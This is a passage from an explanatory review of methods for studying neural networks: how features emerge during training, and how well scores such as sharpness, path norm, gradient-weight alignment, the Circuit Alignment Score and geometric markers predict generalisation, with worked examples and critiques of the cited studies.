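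Ablation provides more independent evidence, because it measures an effect on the model's output. In one task used by Ge and colleagues, the model had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's contribution from gradients, then removed the most important features or kept only those. A few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance, and randomly chosen features had much less effect.

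The result was weaker on a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Removing the top features badly damaged performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

The random control in these ablations uses other latents from the same trained crosscoder. It shows that the chosen latents matter more than the rest, but it doesn't test whether a crosscoder with partly random directions would do just as well. Testing that would require a baseline like those of Korznikov and colleagues.

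The timing of feature emergence is more reliable than the identity of any single feature. Ge and colleagues found emergent features rising around step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M models with different random initialisations and in a version of GPT-2. A different text collection and half as many checkpoints also gave nearly the same pattern. But one concept can split into several latents, each active during a different part of training. For example, three latents for repeated text appeared and vanished one after another, and larger crosscoders produced more splits. The sudden disappearance of a latent therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost a feature.

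*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time and estimates how much each feature affects the model's output at each one. This helps to show whether the model uses a feature or only contains it. In Pythia-1B, a feature that detected the letters "-ans" had 53 per cent of its total effect at the first of three checkpoints and 15 per cent at the last. Over training, detectors of particular tokens gave way to features for broader grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. The features kept changing in this way after accuracy on the task had levelled off.

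## Scores meant to predict accuracy on new data

Some scores are designed to predict how well a network will do on new data, not to describe its features. A useful score must correctly rank networks that weren't used to design it, keep working when the architecture or training recipe changes, and beat simple baselines.

The baseline for a score depends on the kind of new data. If new inputs come from the training distribution, 1,000 held-out labelled examples are enough to measure an accuracy near 90 per cent to within about one percentage point, so a score is useful only if it saves labels or time. If the distribution shifts and nobody has labels for the new data, the obvious baseline is accuracy on held-out data from the old distribution.

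### A comparison of 40 measures

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main experiment used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs for each of the 2,187 combinations. Training stopped at the same low training loss for every network, because differences in that loss would have helped to predict the results.

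The target was the generalisation gap, which is the error on new data minus the training error. The team compared two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four networks form six pairs, so a score that orders five of the pairs correctly has τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A high τ can be misleading. Depth strongly affects the gap, so a score that reflected only depth, and was random for networks of equal depth, would reach a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. A score based on depth alone can succeed on only one of the seven settings, and its average falls to 0.11.

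| Score | τ over all pairs | Average with one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on the layers' largest singular values | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.714 | 0.487 |

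The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. Sharpness is high if changing the weights by a small amount relative to their size can noticeably raise the training error. Sharpness was the most successful type of measure in the study.

The distance of the weights from their starting values is related to representation change. Networks whose weights had moved further tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, as the negative correlations show. But the relationship reversed when only depth varied (τ = 0.526), so the distance cannot be used to compare networks of different depths.

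### What later tests changed

Averages can hide such reversals. If a score ranks networks perfectly in nine situations and backwards in a tenth, its average τ is still 0.8. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticised averaging for this reason and examined families of situations in which one setting changes. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none predicted the effects of changes in width or depth well.

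Predicting the gap is also different from predicting accuracy. A network with 0 per cent training error and 10 per cent test error has a larger gap than one with 20 and 25 per cent, but it is more accurate on new data. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) found that, in language models, measures of the weights' scale predicted the gap, while measures of the shape of the weights' eigenvalue distributions predicted model quality.

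Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Position* that small changes in training can completely alter a measure while hardly changing the test error. They trained a 50-layer convolutional network on pictures of clothing, using training sets of different sizes. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000.

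A second experiment tracked the path norm after the network had fitted every training example. The norm fell slowly under stochastic gradient descent but rose about a hundredfold under Adam, although the test errors stayed similar.

Some measures fail because they are too stable. One score, based on a theoretical bound on the error, barely changed with the choice of optimiser, but it also gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which differ greatly in difficulty. A different bound, which estimates how likely random weights are to fit the training labels, did track difficulty. But it uses an approximation that leaves out feature learning, and Zhang and Louis note that it therefore cannot show how training affects generalisation.

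### Gradient-weight alignment

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, propose a score that needs only the training examples and their labels. For example i with loss ℓᵢ, it starts from the cosine similarity between the weights w and the direction in which that example pushes them:

γᵢ = cos(−∇ℓᵢ, w).

A step on the example would strengthen the existing weights if γᵢ is positive and work against them if it is negative. In practice, the team uses only the readout's weights and gradients, because gradients in earlier layers are less stable and cosines tend to shrink towards zero in high dimensions.

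Suppose there are two classes, the readout has weight vector v for the first and −v for the second, and the hidden activations are h. The formula then reduces to the cosine between v and h for an example labelled with the first class, and to minus that cosine for an example labelled with the second. With v = (1, 0) and h = (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.8 under the first label and −0.8 under the second. A wrong label that the network hasn't yet learned therefore lowers the average score.

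Memorisation is harder to detect, because an example's score becomes positive once the network has fitted the wrong label. The score may still be small if the example lies close to the boundary between the classes. In this two-class case, a network that has fitted shuffled labels has a positive score on every training example, so only the size of the scores could show that it has memorised the labels.

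The full measure combines the scores from all training examples:

GWA = mean(γ) / (excess kurtosis(γ) + 1.2).

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and higher when a few examples have extreme scores. With a mean of 0.3, a bell curve gives 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, while a distribution with an excess kurtosis of 3 gives 0.3/4.2 = 0.07. Dividing by 1.2 plus the excess kurtosis is meant to penalise networks in which a few unusual examples have a large influence. This relies on the scores having a single peak, as they did in the experiments. If the scores split into two groups of similar size, the excess kurtosis can fall below −1.2, which changes the sign of the measure.

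Hölzl and colleagues used the measure to decide when to stop training. They kept the weights from when the measure peaked and compared the result with that of stopping based on accuracy on held-out images. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs. ViT is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

| Network and data | 10% of images held out | 1% held out | Alignment, none held out |
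|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10% | 79.99% | 81.57% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23% | 74.75% | 75.70% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01% | 73.46% | 73.28% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86% | 90.62% | 89.73% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24% | 71.60% | 71.25% |

Alignment does about as well as held-out images and adds very little computing time. But most of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs, and the networks in the last column also had more images to train on. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet, the choice of stopping point hardly mattered. Two other stopping rules never stopped training early, and the networks trained with them reached 71.23 per cent.

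The team also found a strong correlation between a network's highest average alignment and its test accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images. But the networks differed in how many of their training labels were wrong. Wrong labels lower both alignment and accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if alignment couldn't rank networks trained on the same data. Jiang and colleagues had warned against testing measures by varying the share of random labels.

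The scores of individual images have a clearer use in finding wrong labels. In a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, nearly all the images with negative scores were mislabelled.

Pretrained networks need a different stopping rule because their alignment starts high, dips and then rises again. A high value early in fine-tuning doesn't mean that training is complete, so the rule is to find the minimum first and then the peak after it.

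### The Circuit Alignment Score

Held-out images from the training distribution are less informative when a network will face a different kind of image. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) address this out-of-distribution (OOD) case in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They ask whether a network processes a class the same way in different domains, such as photographs and paintings.

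For each class and domain, they extract a circuit, a small graph of the units that matter most for recognising the class:

1. Set one unit at a time to zero and measure how much the output for the correct class changes.
2. Keep the K units with the largest effects in each layer.
3. Connect two units in successive layers if setting the first to zero changes the activation of the second.

A graph kernel then measures the similarity of two circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. Entry Sᵢⱼ of a matrix S is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is the mean of the diagonal entries minus the mean of the rest.

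Suppose the two classes are dogs and horses, and the domains are photographs and paintings:

| | Dog, paintings | Horse, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse, photographs | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The diagonal mean is 0.7 and the mean of the other entries is 0.25, so the CAS is 0.45. If the network used a different circuit for dogs in paintings, the entry 0.8 might fall to 0.4, which would lower the CAS to 0.25. The CAS would also fall to 0.25 if the circuit for dogs in photographs became more like the one for horses in paintings, raising the entry 0.3 to 0.7. A reader can tell these two problems apart from the matrix but not from the CAS alone.

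The main test used 48 networks, covering four architectures, three forms of regularisation and four training methods. The training methods were ordinary training and three techniques that encourage features to work across domains. In the PACS dataset, the four domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, all showing the same seven kinds of object. The team trained the networks on three domains and measured their accuracy on the fourth. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and this accuracy, for PACS and two larger datasets.

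| Score | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

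CKA, SVCCA and representational similarity analysis compare activations. SVCCA finds correlated directions in two sets of activations, and representational similarity analysis compares the distances between inputs. None was designed to predict accuracy. The paper also describes their inputs inconsistently, as graph embeddings of the circuits in one place and as last-layer activations in another. The advantage on PACS falls from 0.30 to 0.15 against the more demanding baseline, which is accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

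Sharpness did best in the 2019 comparison but is almost useless here. A measure that predicts the generalisation gap on one distribution may therefore predict accuracy on another poorly.

The models clustered by training method. Ordinary training had low scores and low accuracy, while invariant risk minimisation had high values of both. A score that only identified the training method could therefore have looked successful, as depth did in the earlier study. The correlation within each method was still between 0.89 and 0.96, which counts against this explanation. However, each of these groups mixed architectures and forms of regularisation, so they are less strictly controlled than groups that differ in one setting.

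### The assumption and the data behind the score

The paper proves only one of the two parts of its guarantee. The theorem bounds the chance that two networks are ranked in the wrong order when the score is computed from M sampled domains. If their true scores differ by m, and this difference varies between domains with standard deviation σ, the chance is at most σ²/(Mm²). With σ = m = 0.1, the bound is 1/3 for three domains and 1/100 for a hundred. More domains therefore give a better estimate of the CAS ranking, but the theorem doesn't show that this ranking matches accuracy.

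To connect the two, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher accuracy across domains always has a higher CAS. They prove a result only for perfect accuracy, and otherwise check the assumption on the same 48 networks that provide the main result. The correlation of 0.88 is therefore both the evidence for the assumption and the prediction that the assumption is meant to justify. Ranking new networks with different architectures and training methods would be an independent test.

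The same networks also influenced the choice of K. The correlation with accuracy peaked at the reported values, which are 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. On PACS, the correlation was 0.71 with K = 5 and 0.83 with K = 164. The choice of K therefore affects the correlation, but a poor choice need not remove the advantage over held-out accuracy. The paper also suggests choosing K at the point where adding more units barely improves the circuit's accuracy, a method that doesn't require results from the new domain.

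The method needs labelled images as well as the network's weights, although the abstract describes prediction from "weights alone". It uses labelled images of every class to find the circuits, and these must come from at least two domains so that the circuits can be compared. Before extracting the circuits, the team also inserts small trainable modules into a pretrained network and trains them on the source domains. The method uses no images or labels from the new domain.

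With only one source domain, the score can't compare domains, and its correlation with accuracy was between about 0.39 and 0.52. Someone with labelled images from several domains could also train on all but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. This would take extra training runs, but it directly tests performance under a shift. The paper does not include this method among its baselines.

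### Geometry and transfer to new classes

A network may also have to recognise classes that were absent from its training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) try to predict how useful the network's features will be for recognising the new classes, using only data from the original task. They measure performance by fitting a linear probe to the new classes.

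Their markers come from a formula for critical dimension, which measures how easily random projections of the activations separate the classes:

critical dimension = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)).

Here P is the number of classes, and D and R are the effective dimension and effective radius of each class's cloud of activations. The utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them. With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers the critical dimension from 11.1 to 8.9, which makes the original classes easier to separate.

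For new classes, however, a low D often means worse performance. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can discard fur colour, which it would need to tell breeds of cat apart. Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, then fitted probes to the classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy differed widely on the new classes, and those with lower D and Ψ generally did worse. The comparison makes sense only between trained networks with similar accuracy, because untrained networks also have a high D.

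The team then applied the markers to public networks trained on ImageNet. For each of 20 architectures there were two sets of weights, and the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The markers gave a verdict when D and Ψ both favoured the same set. Across nine new datasets, the verdicts were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. (The text counts 15 architectures with a verdict, but the results table lists 14, which matches the 126 comparisons.)

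The weights with higher ImageNet accuracy were the better choice in only 40 of these comparisons. For one architecture, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 79.7 per cent but lowered accuracy in identifying aircraft models from 40.4 to 23.0 per cent.

Always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, seven fewer than the markers. The markers pointed to the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, so the whole difference comes from the one architecture where they pointed to the newer weights. The older and newer weights also came from different training recipes, which could have affected both the geometry and the transfer. For the largest vision transformer, the markers were right on only one of nine datasets.

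The result also depends on the type of shift. When the classes stayed the same but the images were corrupted, for example by blur or noise, compression was not linked to poor performance. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor in that case, although it sometimes failed.
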